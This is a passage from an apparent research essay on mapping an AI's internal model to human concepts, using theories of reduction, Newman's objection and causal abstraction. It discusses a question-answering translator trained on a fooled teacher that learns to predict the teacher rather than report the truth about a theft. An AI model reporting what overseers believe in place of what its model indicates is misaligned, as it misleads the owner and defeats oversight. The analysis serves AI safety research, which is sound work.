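The condition is strong because J has to be fixed in *every* model of the theory, including very strange ones. People who believe in supervenience usually have a narrower class of possible worlds in mind, such as those that obey the actual laws of physics. Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson pointed out in 1975 that supervenience can then hold without definability.

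Suppose, for example, that each possible world is a vault containing some finite number of coins and nothing else, and that the only basic relation in the AI's language is being the same coin. The coins in a world determine whether their number is even. With enough variables, the language can express "there are exactly four coins" or "there are at least ten". But any single formula fails to distinguish between totals above some number, so no formula is true of all the even totals and none of the odd ones. Beth's theorem doesn't apply here because any first-order theory that allows every finite number of coins also has models with infinitely many, and in those models nothing determines whether the number counts as even.

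An actual network avoids this problem because it has finitely many states. A layer that holds 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^160,000 possible states. If the layer's state determines whether a concept applies, one could in principle define the concept by listing the states where it does, but the list may be too long to write down. For example, 100 switches can be set in 2⁹⁹ ways (about 6 × 10²⁹) that leave an even number of them on. Nobody could list them all, but a program that counts the switches needs only a line or two. Beth's theorem doesn't guarantee that such a short definition exists. Harvey Friedman showed in 1976 that no computable function of a theory's length limits how long the shortest definition may be.

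### Three patterns of mismatch

Jade is a one-to-many case, in which one human concept corresponds to several of the AI's. The correspondence map c can still be a function, since it may send both jadeite and nephrite to "jade". The question-answerer needs all the counterparts to answer correctly. If the map omits nephrite, for example, the question-answerer will say there is no jade when only nephrite is present. Even a complete map will discard differences that the owner might have wanted to know about.

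In a many-to-one case, people draw a distinction that the AI's model lacks. For example, jewellers distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, but the AI's model might describe a stone only by its chemical elements and crystal structure. The answer to "Is the mined diamond in the vault?" then doesn't supervene on the AI's state, so no function c can recover it. An honest question-answerer could say that the vault contains a diamond and give a probability that it was mined, based on how common mined diamonds are. A better map wouldn't help unless the AI first learned the difference.

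Money is a many-to-many case. A payment may consist of copper or paper, and a copper disc may be a coin or a washer. Fodor said that such categories cross-classify the physical ones. A list of materials can't identify the money in the vault, because whether a disc is a coin depends on who made it and whether shops accept it. If the AI's model includes those facts, c still exists, but nobody can build it by pairing terms one at a time. The question-answerer has to combine information from many parts of the model. Fodor thought that the words of ordinary languages "quite certainly" cross-classify physical kinds, so we should expect this pattern in many everyday questions.

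## Reduction that is only approximate

A human theory can be slightly false by the standards of a finer one even when every term in it has a clear counterpart. For example, reducing Galileo's law of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics needs no bridge laws, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two theories are inconsistent. Under Galileo's law, a body falling freely near the Earth's surface has a constant acceleration, while under Newton's theory its acceleration increases as it gets closer to the Earth's centre.

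At height h above the surface, Newton's theory gives the acceleration as

g(h) = g₀ × [R/(R + h)]²,

where g₀ is its value at the surface and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Over a 100-metre drop, the acceleration varies by only about 0.003 percent. If we ignore the air, the fall takes about 4.5 seconds, and Galileo's law underestimates this by about 60 millionths of a second. But 400 km up, gravity is about 11 percent weaker than at the surface. A body released from rest there would take about 300 seconds to fall, again ignoring the air, whereas Galileo's law predicts 285.

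In 1970 Nagel acknowledged that reductions involve approximations, and argued that these approximations could count among the auxiliary assumptions of a deduction. This keeps the form of his account but makes it less appealing, because a deduction that assumes something false, such as that gravity is equally strong at all heights, doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. Philosophers who treat reduction as approximate accept this, and ask how close the old theory comes to the new one and under what conditions.

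### A corrected version of the old theory

Schaffner's *Approaches to Reduction* (1967) compared four existing accounts and proposed a more general one. In this account, the reducing theory, together with any bridge laws, yields a corrected version of the old theory T, called T*, rather than T itself. T* must be "strongly analogous" to T, predict more accurately than T in almost all cases, show why T was wrong, and explain why T worked as well as it did.

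The formula for g(h) is a corrected version of Galileo's law that includes the distance from the Earth's centre. It shows that leaving this distance out hardly matters for drops that are tiny compared with the Earth's radius. Schaffner's main example was the reduction of optics to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to modify Fresnel's laws, which describe how strongly a surface reflects and refracts polarized light. The modified laws give predictions very close to those of the original laws.

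Much depends on what "strongly analogous" means. Schaffner wrote that T* should be closely similar to T or give numerical predictions "very close" to those of T. Votsis and Schurz call him "cagey" on the subject. Similar numbers may not be enough, since in Feyerabend's example impetus and momentum have the same value but differ in meaning. "Very close" is also undefined until someone specifies how large an error is acceptable.

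### Recovering the old theory as a limit

In 1973 Thomas Nickles distinguished two things that people call reduction. One is Nagel's kind of derivation, which explains one theory by another. The two theories typically describe the same phenomena at different levels, as thermodynamics and molecular mechanics do. The other is limiting reduction, in which scientists recover an older theory from its successor by a mathematical operation, such as letting some quantity shrink towards zero. This helps explain why the older theory succeeded and can justify continuing to use it.

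Momentum is the standard example. In special relativity, a body of mass m and speed v has momentum γmv, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

and c is the speed of light. Keeping only the first term of the series gives Newton's formula, mv. For a spacecraft travelling at 10 km per second, the second term is about six parts in ten billion, so Newton's formula is excellent. At half the speed of light, it gives a momentum about 13 percent too low.

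Nickles thought that limits like this could sometimes explain what "strongly analogous" means. Here the corrected theory is Newton's formula plus a series of corrections whose importance depends on the speed. But Rosaler, in *Local Reduction in Physics*, objects that the limit can't be meant literally. Since c is fixed, v/c can reach zero only if v does, and the result would be a theory in which nothing moves. Physicists use the first few terms of the series at low but non-zero speeds. Rosaler also complains that nobody has defined in general what it means for one whole theory to be the limit of another.

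Other philosophers have tried to define closeness directly. In the "structuralist" approach of the 1980s, a theory is a collection of models, and a mathematical structure called a topology specifies which models are close to each other. The original version was too permissive, because it could count an arbitrary mathematical link between unrelated theories as a reduction. Franklin (2026) argues in *Against Rigour* that the pursuit of rigour has distracted philosophers from the questions that led them to study reduction, and defends informal standards. Informal standards may be enough for physicists, who can examine each case, but they would be less useful in an automatic question-answerer, which has to decide without such a review whether an approximation is good enough.

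### One mapping for each system

Rosaler proposes looking for reductions between models of a single system instead of between whole theories. The argument compares a block on a spring with an electric charge of the same mass that moves along a narrow tunnel through the centre of a uniformly charged ball. Each oscillates because a force pulls it back towards the middle in proportion to how far away it is. If the forces are equally strong and we ignore friction and radiation, classical physics uses one model for both.

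Quantum mechanics describes the charge and the block very differently. For the charge, the electric potential in the classical model also appears in the quantum equation. For the block, physicists have to derive the spring's smooth pull from the behaviour of its atoms, and at that scale the potential fluctuates wildly. No single derivation covers both systems. Other reductions are more uniform. Rosaler mentions that one derivation connects Kepler's laws with Newton's theory for all the planets.

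A local reduction still needs a mapping from the finer model to the coarser one. For the flask of gas, predicting and translating gave the same result in either order: c(F′(s′)) = F(c(s′)). Rosaler relaxes this condition. In the same notation, with t for the time over which we predict, it becomes

|c(F′(s′, t)) − F(c(s′), t)| < 2δ

for every state s′ in a domain d and every time t from 0 to τ. Here δ is the largest error that the coarser model makes about the real system in the cases where it works, and τ is how long it works for. If the finer model is at least as accurate once we translate its predictions, the two predictions can differ by at most 2δ. The domain d also has to be large enough to cover all the cases in which the coarser model works.

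A falling ball's state consists of its height and speed, and c leaves both unchanged. Let d contain balls released from rest at heights of up to 100 metres, with no air, and let τ be the 4.5 seconds that the longest fall takes. The heights predicted by Newton's theory and Galileo's law then never differ by more than 3 millimetres. The same mapping is useless for a ball released at 400 km, which is still about 39 km up when Galileo's law predicts that it will land.

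Some mappings give absurd results outside their domain. To get from quantum to classical mechanics, Rosaler maps a quantum state to its average position and momentum. This works for a narrow wave packet, a state concentrated in a region so small that the force hardly varies across it. But if a particle is equally likely to turn up in either of two separate boxes, its average position is in the gap between them, where nobody would ever find it.

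Rosaler says we can't choose δ and τ freely, because they depend on how well the coarser model fits the real system. If we could, almost any mapping would meet the condition with a large δ and a short τ. Rosaler therefore argues in *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation* that nobody can establish a reduction just by comparing the mathematics of two theories. Rosaler doesn't claim that the condition is sufficient, because c may have to preserve more than how the system changes over time.

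The time limit can be hard to guess. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, estimated that if Hyperion were isolated, quantum effects would suppress the chaos after only about 37 years. But sunlight disturbs the moon's quantum state enough to restore the classical behaviour almost at once. Whether the classical model works for the next century therefore depends on sunlight, which the model leaves out because sunlight has too little energy to affect the tumbling directly.

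### When the limit is singular

So far, the finer theory approaches the coarser one smoothly. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, written by the philosopher Robert Batterman, uses two equations to show how this can fail. The solutions of

x² + x − 9ε = 0

get closer and closer to 0 and −1 as ε shrinks, and these are the solutions when ε is zero. This is a regular limit. By contrast,

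εx² + x − 9 = 0

has two solutions for every positive ε. When ε is 0.001, they are about 8.92 and −1,009. As ε shrinks further, the negative solution runs off towards minus infinity, and when ε is zero only x = 9 remains. Batterman calls a limit singular when, as here, what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens close to it.

Berry (2002), in *Singular Limits*, argues that most limits connecting physical theories are singular, and gives the example of two flashlights shining on a wall. In the ray theory of light, two equal beams are twice as bright as one. In the wave theory, they interfere, and the brightness at any point can range from zero to four times that of a single beam. As the wavelength shrinks, the bright and dark fringes get narrower, but the brightness still varies between zero and four instead of approaching two. We get two by averaging over the fringes, which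 is reasonable because eyes can't resolve them and the waves from two flashlights don't stay in step. A mapping from waves to "twice as bright" therefore has to account for who or what is looking.

Rainbows are a harder case. Raindrops focus sunlight at a particular angle, and a surface or line where rays focus this way is called a caustic. Ray theory puts the main bow in the right place and, as Physics Today's *Somewhere under the rainbow* explains, accounts for the dark band above it. But it predicts infinitely bright light on the caustic, and it can't explain supernumerary bows, the faint extra arcs that sometimes appear just inside the main one. According to Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows*, Thomas Young explained these in 1803 by the interference of waves, and George Airy developed a fuller theory more than thirty years later.

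Batterman argues that the wave theory is not enough by itself either. Raindrops vary in shape, yet rainbows have the same general pattern. Explaining this requires showing that the caustic keeps its form when the drops change shape, and caustics are features of families of rays. Gordon Belot objected that the mathematics of the wave theory already contains the necessary structures, so a mathematician who had never heard of rays could derive the pattern. Batterman replied in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"* (2004) that anyone who explains how the drop's shape affects the pattern has to mention the lines of concentrated light that leave the drop, and those lines are the rays. He denied that this commits him to rays being real.

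Belot's argument is good reason to think that an AI that modelled only waves could predict a rainbow. Batterman's point is more about what it takes to understand one. That still matters for translation, because people would find "a bright arc where the rays bunch together, with fringes beside it" much easier to follow than a solution of the wave equation. This description takes the arc's position from the ray theory and the fringes from the wave theory.

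Sometimes neither old description fits. At a fluid's critical point, liquid and vapour merge, and Berry notes that the fluid never looks like a smooth continuum, however large a region we average over. The question "Is it liquid or vapour?" then has no good answer in its own terms, and a person would need new concepts to understand what the fluid is doing.

### Butterfield's reply

Batterman thinks singular limits show that reduction fails. Berry does not draw this conclusion, and holds that all the sciences are compatible and that scientists can work out detailed links between them. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) gives a general argument that emergence is compatible with reduction. By emergence he means behaviour that is robust and that is new compared with, for example, the behaviour of a system's parts. By reduction he means roughly what Nagel did.

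Butterfield claims that scientists can often deduce the new behaviour by letting some number N, such as the number of molecules, go to infinity, and that a weaker version of that behaviour already appears when N is finite. Only the weaker version is physically real, since real systems have finitely many parts.

Boiling illustrates both claims. Thermodynamics treats it as a sudden jump in certain quantities. In statistical mechanics, which describes the molecules, these quantities change continuously for any finite number of molecules and jump only in the infinite limit. A kettle contains finitely many molecules, yet the water in it boils. The function tanh(Nx) shows how a continuous change can look like a jump. For any finite N, it rises smoothly from near −1 to near 1, with most of the rise between x = −2/N and x = 2/N. If N is 10²⁵, roughly the number of molecules in a cup or two of water,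 no instrument could distinguish the rise from a jump. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, develop the argument for changes like boiling.

*Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* agrees with Butterfield and adds that the two sides often compare different things. Reduction connects a fluid's thermodynamic description to its molecular one, whereas emergence appears when we compare a few molecules with very many.

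This reply is convincing about what finite systems do. Butterfield's four main examples don't include optics, but the flashlights seem to fit, because the fringes become too fine to see long before the wavelength reaches zero. The reply is less effective against Batterman's claim about explanation, because deducing a pattern doesn't necessarily make it easy to understand. In translation, if "boiling" meant a strict mathematical jump, the true answer to "Did the kettle boil?" would always be "no", so a useful mapping has to send the word to the very steep change that actually occurs.

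### A patchwork of mappings

In *The Cheshire cat problem and a return to roots*, Schaffner (2006) concluded that sweeping reductions of one science to another are largely a myth. They are rare even in physics, and in biology reduction yields only "fragmentary patchy explanations". Some pluralists, including Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré, doubt even local reductions and deny that physics covers everything that other descriptions cover.

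If local reductions are the best we can get, we should expect the correspondence map c to consist of many local mappings too. A question-answerer would keep a record of the states each mapping applies to, how long it stays reliable and how large its errors can be. One mapping would identify a diamond among the particles. It would tolerate small errors, since a few missing atoms don't affect whether the diamond is in the vault. Another mapping, for "inside the vault", would rely on the metal walls. If one of the AI's plans melted them, that mapping would stop applying, even though the AI knew exactly where the diamond was.

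The system also needs to tell which domain it is in, and this test has to use the AI's model rather than the human one. Galileo's law contains no term for the distance to the Earth's centre, so someone who knew only that law couldn't work out where it fails. Similarly, the owner of the vault can't tell from the footage whether it is reliable. In Rosaler's account, the domain d is a set of states of the finer model, so a system with access to the AI's state could check whether that state lies in d.

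Overlapping mappings provide another check. Suppose two of them describe the same quantity, one with an error of at most δ₁ and the other with an error of at most δ₂. If their answers differ by more than δ₁ + δ₂, at least one mapping is outside its domain or has a wrong error estimate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both mappings might rely on the same misleading camera.

Where no mapping applies, as with "liquid or vapour" at the critical point, extending the nearest one could produce a confident but meaningless answer. The question-answerer should instead report that the distinction has broken down, and describe what is happening in new terms if it can. (Whether an answer within the stated error counts as true is a separate question.)

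The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to find out where each mapping works. Rosaler's error margins and time limits come from comparing the coarser model with real systems, and people have made such comparisons mostly in familiar conditions. A cautious question-answerer would therefore often decline to answer when a plan creates conditions that nobody has studied, and those may be the plans the owner most needs to ask about.

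## Newman's objection to purely structural mappings

Several of the methods described so far identify a machine state by its relations to other things. De Blanc wanted a map that depends only on the structure of the two models, and Lewis picked out the alarm's alert state by what starts it, what it does and what ends it. An argument Newman published in 1928 suggests that relations aren't enough on their own, at least in the purest version of this approach. If they were, a researcher could match the pattern of human concepts to a pattern inside the network and find which state corresponds to "diamond" without already knowing what any of the states stand for.

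### Russell's claim and Newman's theorem

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know both the qualities and the structure of our own perceptions, but only the structure of the world that causes them. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), where he compared this structural knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. He found the idea attractive but objected to the claim that we know only the structure of the external world.

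Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that the first system's relation holds between two members exactly when the second system's relation holds between their partners. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other. The people and the dots needn't have anything else in common.

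Now suppose we know only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure. Newman showed that this tells us nothing about the collection except how many members it has. Let A be a set of objects with a relation R, and let B be any other set of the same size. Because the sizes are equal, there is a one-to-one pairing f from A to B. Define a relation S on B by the rule that

S holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y.

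Then S has the same structure as R, which completes the proof. It never mentions what the members of B are like.

For example, the events of a theft might form a chain of three arrows: a thief enters → the camera fails → the diamond leaves → a buyer pays. We can pair these events, in order, with any four other objects, such as Mars, a teaspoon, the number 7 and Napoleon. S then holds between Mars and the teaspoon, the teaspoon and 7, and 7 and Napoleon, which is also a chain of three arrows. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the objects with the events, and each produces a different chain. So if a researcher knows only that four variables in a network stand in some chain-like relation, 24 dictionaries fit equally well, and "the diamond leaves" could refer to any of the four variables.

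Newman thought Russell's view would make real scientific questions trivial. To say that matter consists of atoms is, roughly, to say that we can describe it well by first describing certain groups of things and then how the groups connect. We could describe the London Underground this way, with a plan of each station and a map that shows each station as a dot. We need evidence to find out whether matter has this structure. But if we know nothing about the relation involved, the answer is "yes" for any collection of the right size.

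### Which relations count

Newman showed that the problem remains even if we exclude relations that are only lists of pairs, like the one between Mars and the teaspoon. He called such relations "fictitious". Suppose four objects are named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure links the first to each of the others and contains no other links. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has exactly this structure and, though trivial, is more than a list of pairs.

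Requiring the relation to be *important* would not help Russell's defender. On Russell's view, we know only which things these relations connect, so we have no way to compare their importance. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as two events being close together in space and time.

Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* quotes a letter in which Russell told Newman that the claim to know only structure was "either false or trivial". Russell added that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between our perceptions and the rest of the world. Landini's *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2017) argues that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not", so Russell's understanding of the problem is less clear than it seems.

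The theorem holds only if we are free to choose the relation. Newman noted that a statement about the structure of a definite, given relation can be important. Researchers who study a network have such relations, because they can measure which variables affect which. Suppose that among four variables w, x, y and z, y affects w, w affects z, z affects x, and there are no other effects. Then only one of the 24 dictionaries preserves the chain of events, and it translates "the diamond leaves" as z.

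Even a definite relation can leave some choice of dictionary. If the four variables affected one another in a ring, and the four human concepts did too, four dictionaries would preserve all the arrows, one for each starting point. Likewise, if the two ends of one of de Blanc's corridors are alike, swapping left and right throughout preserves every relation, so something besides structure has to determine which end the agent wanted to reach. Lutz (2017) draws a similar distinction in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*. Knowledge that singles out a structure in this stronger sense is far from trivial, but it still doesn't tell us which objects are which.

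### Ramsey sentences and the number of things

Newman's argument also threatens definitions that rely on Ramsey sentences, which replace a theory's theoretical terms with variables. In 1985, Demopoulos and Friedman argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone, provided the world contains the right number of things.

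Suppose the owner of the vault has recordings from three nights and holds this theory:

- Each recording comes from one state of the vault, and different recordings come from different states.
- A recording shows a diamond exactly when it comes from a state in which the diamond is present.

If a thief took the diamond on Tuesday and faked the picture, the theory is false. To form its Ramsey sentence, we replace "comes from" with a variable relation X and "in which the diamond is present" with a variable property Y. The Ramsey sentence is true despite the theft, because we can match the three recordings to any three states of the vault and let Y be the property of being matched to a recording that shows a diamond. It could be false only if the vault had fewer than three states.

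Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved an exact version of the claim in 2004. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The theory has finitely many axioms, and its language has separate variables for observable and unobservable objects.
- Each predicate is observational (it concerns only observable objects), theoretical (it concerns only unobservable ones) or mixed (it links the two, like "comes from").
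- The Ramsey sentence replaces both the theoretical and the mixed predicates, but keeps the observational ones.
- "There is a relation" covers every relation of the appropriate sort, including arbitrary lists. Logicians call this full second-order semantics.

The Ramsey sentence is then true if and only if the theory has a model, in the logician's sense, whose observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world and which contains as many unobservable objects as the world does. The proof repeats Newman's construction with two pairings, one for observable objects and one for unobservable ones.

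Ketland also found that Demopoulos and Friedman's condition was slightly too weak, because a theory's observational consequences can all be true even if no model of it has the right observable part. The counterexample treats arithmetic as the observable part and adds the theoretical term "true". The resulting theory implies that some number has a certain property, defined with the added term, but also that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every ordinary number. Every model of the theory must therefore contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Yet all the theory's purely arithmetical consequences are true, because, as the logician Volker Halbach showed, they already follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

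*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) sets out the argument that, given the theorem, the Ramsey sentence amounts to two claims, that the theory is right about everything observable and that there are a certain number of things. This is still a serious problem for the owner of the vault, because a translation that only has to satisfy the Ramsey sentence must get the footage right but can assign almost anything to "the diamond is present".

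### Putnam's paradox and Lewis's answer

Putnam applied a similar argument to language in general. An ideal theory, one that is consistent and fits every observation, has a model with as many objects as the world, apart from some special cases. Pairing those objects with real ones gives every word a referent in a way that makes the theory true. If nothing else determines what words refer to, an ideal theory can't be false. Putnam accepted this conclusion and used it against certain forms of realism.

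Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, called the conclusion incredible and blamed an assumption he named global descriptivism, the view that all our words get their referents together, from whatever makes our total theory true. The argument does not refute local descriptivism, which defines new terms with words that already have meanings. Lewis's method for defining terms by their roles is local in this sense.

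Putnam argued that stating a further constraint, such as that words must refer to their causes, just adds more theory, and one can reinterpret the word "cause" along with everything else. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, which is different from making a sentence about it true.

The same difference matters in training a translator. If a programmer adds "'diamond' refers to a simple variable" to the list of statements that the translator must make true, the translator can satisfy it by giving "simple" a strange meaning. The programmer can prevent this by letting the translator choose only from a short list of variables.

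Lewis preferred a constraint on the referents themselves, which he credited to G. H. Merrill. Classes of things that reflect real similarities in nature are more eligible to be what a word refers to. In Lewis's examples, the silver things are the most eligible, followed by the metal things, the green things, and then the "grue" things, which are green if examined before some date and otherwise blue. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between eligible referents and a true theory, so a word can have a fairly unnatural referent if people's use of it requires one. Philosophers disagree about how large a part this constraint played in Lewis's thinking. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that it affected his account of meaning only through his account of rationality.

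Carnap had tried something similar in 1928. He wanted to define his system's one basic relation purely by its structure, but saw that infinitely many relations would fit. He therefore restricted the choice to "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that we can experience, and suggested treating "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to regard the resulting definition as purely logical. Lewis avoids that criticism because he treats naturalness as a feature of the world.

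Naturalness would rule out most of the absurd translations, since no sensible measure would favour the property of being matched to a certain recording under an arbitrary pairing. But it wouldn't exclude the most tempting mistake, because "the cable carries a picture of a diamond" also describes a natural physical property. Wentworth's natural latents are one way to measure something like naturalness, and in the earlier example of two clips from one night, the picture satisfied the conditions for a natural latent better than the diamond did. A strong preference for natural referents could also exclude correct translations of words like "money", whose instances have little in common physically.

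### Fixed words, causes and histories

Newman's remedy was to keep at least one relation whose meaning we already know. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, similarly replies that the charge of triviality leaves out the central role of observation in science. That reply does little to answer Ketland, whose theorem already keeps the observational terms fixed. Fixing further terms helps, however. In the chain of four events, fixing the referent of one event leaves 6 dictionaries, fixing two leaves 2, and fixing three leaves 1.

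It matters which terms we fix. Suppose "comes from" keeps its ordinary meaning in the theory of the three recordings, so that each recording is paired with the state that produced it. Y can still be the property of producing a recording that shows a diamond, and the vault had that property on Tuesday, when the diamond was gone. To rule out this interpretation of Y, the owner also has to fix words like "carbon" and "pedestal", and each of these needs its own translation.

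In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, Melia and Saatsi (2006) agree that a defender of structure needn't replace all the terms that the formal proof replaces with variables, but they show that related versions of the argument are harder to block. They consider limiting the variables to natural, intrinsic, qualitative or causal properties, and conclude that the best response is to add expressions like "it is physically necessary that" to the theory.

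For the vault, this would require a lawful connection between Y and the recordings. A list of states from three particular nights would no longer be enough, because it implies nothing about what would happen under other conditions. But Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this solution effectively requires the limits on properties that Melia and Saatsi reject. Without such limits, we can choose separately, for each physically possible night, which states have Y, and Newman's construction will work on all of them. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) gives a pessimistic assessment of the whole approach, because the approach leads to implausible conclusions about which theories are equivalent.

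Researchers who study networks have an advantage here because they can change a variable and see what happens, instead of only stating that some causal relation exists. This identifies the relation, but the things it relates may still be any combinations of the network's variables. If those combinations can be as complicated as we like, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly general conditions.

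Another approach uses a term's history to help determine what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. History can also settle cases that structure leaves open. An unlabelled drawing of small balls circling a large one might show the solar system or an early model of the atom, and knowing who drew it and why would help decide which. For a network, researchers could save copies throughout training, note when each variable first appears, and record which examples it responded to at the time.

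Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models already have the right kind of history, particularly those tuned with human feedback. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) denies that a word's history generally determines what it refers to. Ostertag was replying to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who used the history of words to argue that text from language models can refer to things. On their view, "water" refers to H₂O and not to an indistinguishable substance because H₂O is the one involved in the word's history.

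In the vault, if nobody faked any footage during training, histories don't identify which variable means "diamond", because both real diamonds and pictures of diamonds belong to the history of every candidate.

### Scrambled dictionaries

The freedom that Newman described could cause trouble when someone trains a translator to answer questions about an AI's model. In logical terms, the teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the AI's internal states are the things those sentences might be about, and the translator is a dictionary that assigns something in the AI to each human word. Training that rewards the translator only for agreeing with the teacher amounts to a search for any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. The intended dictionary is one of many that do, and the others are scrambled versions of it.

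For example, suppose the AI has variables for whether the vault contains a lump of carbon, whether the camera cable is carrying a picture of a diamond, and whether there are eggs in the guard's fridge. On Tuesday the thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, which fools the teacher.

| Night | Teacher's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Carbon | Picture | Eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | on | on | on |
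| Tuesday | yes | off | on | on |
| Wednesday | no | off | off | off |
| Thursday | yes | on | on | on |

A translator that reads "diamond" as the egg variable agrees with the teacher on all four nights. The correct translator agrees on only three, so training would favour the first translator.

More answers will eliminate coincidences like the eggs. A variable that is on at random half the time has about a one in a million chance of matching 20 answers. A translator that can combine variables has more chances to match by luck. There are about 170 billion ways to choose three variables from 10,000, and a translator could answer "yes" whenever an odd number of the chosen three are on. If the variables are independent, about one of these sets should match 37 answers by luck. A few hundred answers would eliminate practically all of them. But no number of answers will eliminate the picture variable,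 because the teacher's answers depend on the picture.

For any consistent set of answers, the translator could also predict what the teacher will say and then construct a dictionary that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, and logicians know procedures for building one. In a sense the translator would never give a false answer, since each would be true of the AI's states according to its dictionary, but the owner would learn only what the teacher already believed. Penalizing complicated dictionaries might discourage this strategy, but not if predicting the teacher is simpler than understanding the AI.

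When a translation between two human languages is bad, speakers of either language can object, but the AI's predictor can't, so all the correction comes from the teacher's side. One possible remedy is to train the translator to agree with experts who have examined particular parts of the network and worked out what they do. The translator would then have to take the network's structure into account, but it would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts make.

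### Structure that a system uses

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that structural correspondences are too common to determine what a state represents. Drawing on earlier philosophers, especially Nicholas Shea, Williams adds the two-part condition that the system has to exploit the correspondence.

The first is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing responds to the internal relation. For instance, neurons might differ in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something outside the brain. But nothing in the brain responds to those shades, so they don't represent anything.

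The second is that the system succeeds at its task because of the correspondence. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match wouldn't help the frog. By contrast, rats have "place cells" that are active in particular locations, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. In several models of navigation, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest route, so the match between cells and places helps explain why the rat reaches its goal.

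The condition is harder to apply to language models. Researchers found that the similarities between a model's internal states for colour words partly matched the perceived similarities between the colours. The model might be exploiting the structure of colours, or only statistics about how people use colour words, which have a similar structure. To decide between such explanations, Williams suggests altering the internal states so that they match one structure better and the other worse, then seeing which change improves performance more. This requires cases where the two structures differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

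Such a test also requires a standard of success, which Williams takes from the system's training history. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard about it yet, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because most people would still write that. A model that developers had also trained to give truthful answers would fail by giving the same answer.

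In an experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from two language models' internal activity. When they pushed the activity away from a city's correct position, the models became much worse at naming its country, which suggests the models were using the spatial structure. But the researchers didn't test whether word statistics could explain the result instead, and they scored answers against real geography, although both models had learned only to predict text.

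The condition could help the owner of the vault, because the predictor was trained to predict footage. If every recording ended on the night of the theft, tracking the stone might be no more useful than tracking the picture. But if some recordings continue until morning, when the owner opens the vault and finds it empty, a predictor that tracks the stone will do better. Disturbing its stone variable should spoil its predictions for the morning, whereas disturbing its picture variable should mainly spoil those for the night. Researchers could use this difference to tell the variables apart without relying on the teacher's opinion about the night. They would have to run the test on the predictor, because a translator trained to agree with the teacher succeeds by matching the teacher's beliefs. The test would still fail for a theft that never affects any footage, such as one in which the thief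 leaves a replica that nobody examines.

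## Structural matching tested on neural networks

Newman's theorem is less of a problem for a trained network, because researchers can measure many of the relations. They have tested in two ways how much the measured relations narrow the choice of map. Some change a network's internal activity to check whether the network carries out a proposed algorithm. Others try to match two systems of concepts using only the relations within each system.

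### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm affects the output in the same way as making the corresponding change in the network. The usual test works as follows, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025):

1. Write down an algorithm for the network's task and name its intermediate variables.
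2. Choose an alignment map φ, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable.
3. Run the algorithm on two inputs, a "base" and a "source". Then run it on the base again, but give one variable the value it had for the source.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Apply φ to the activity for both inputs, replace the variable's coordinates for the base with those for the source, convert the result back into ordinary activity, and let the network finish.
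5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. Together with a rule for reading each variable's value from its coordinates, φ supplies part of the correspondence map c.

For example, take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its middle layer has two neurons, with activity

h₁ = 2(x + y) + z and h₂ = (x + y) − 2z,

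and its output is (3h₁ − h₂)/5, which always equals x + y + z. The proposed algorithm first computes a subtotal, u = x + y, and then adds z. Neither neuron holds the subtotal, but a simple map recovers it:

u = (2h₁ + h₂)/5 and z = (h₁ − 2h₂)/5.

| | x, y, z | u | z | h₁ | h₂ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Source | 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
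| Base with the source's u | – | 7 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 10 |

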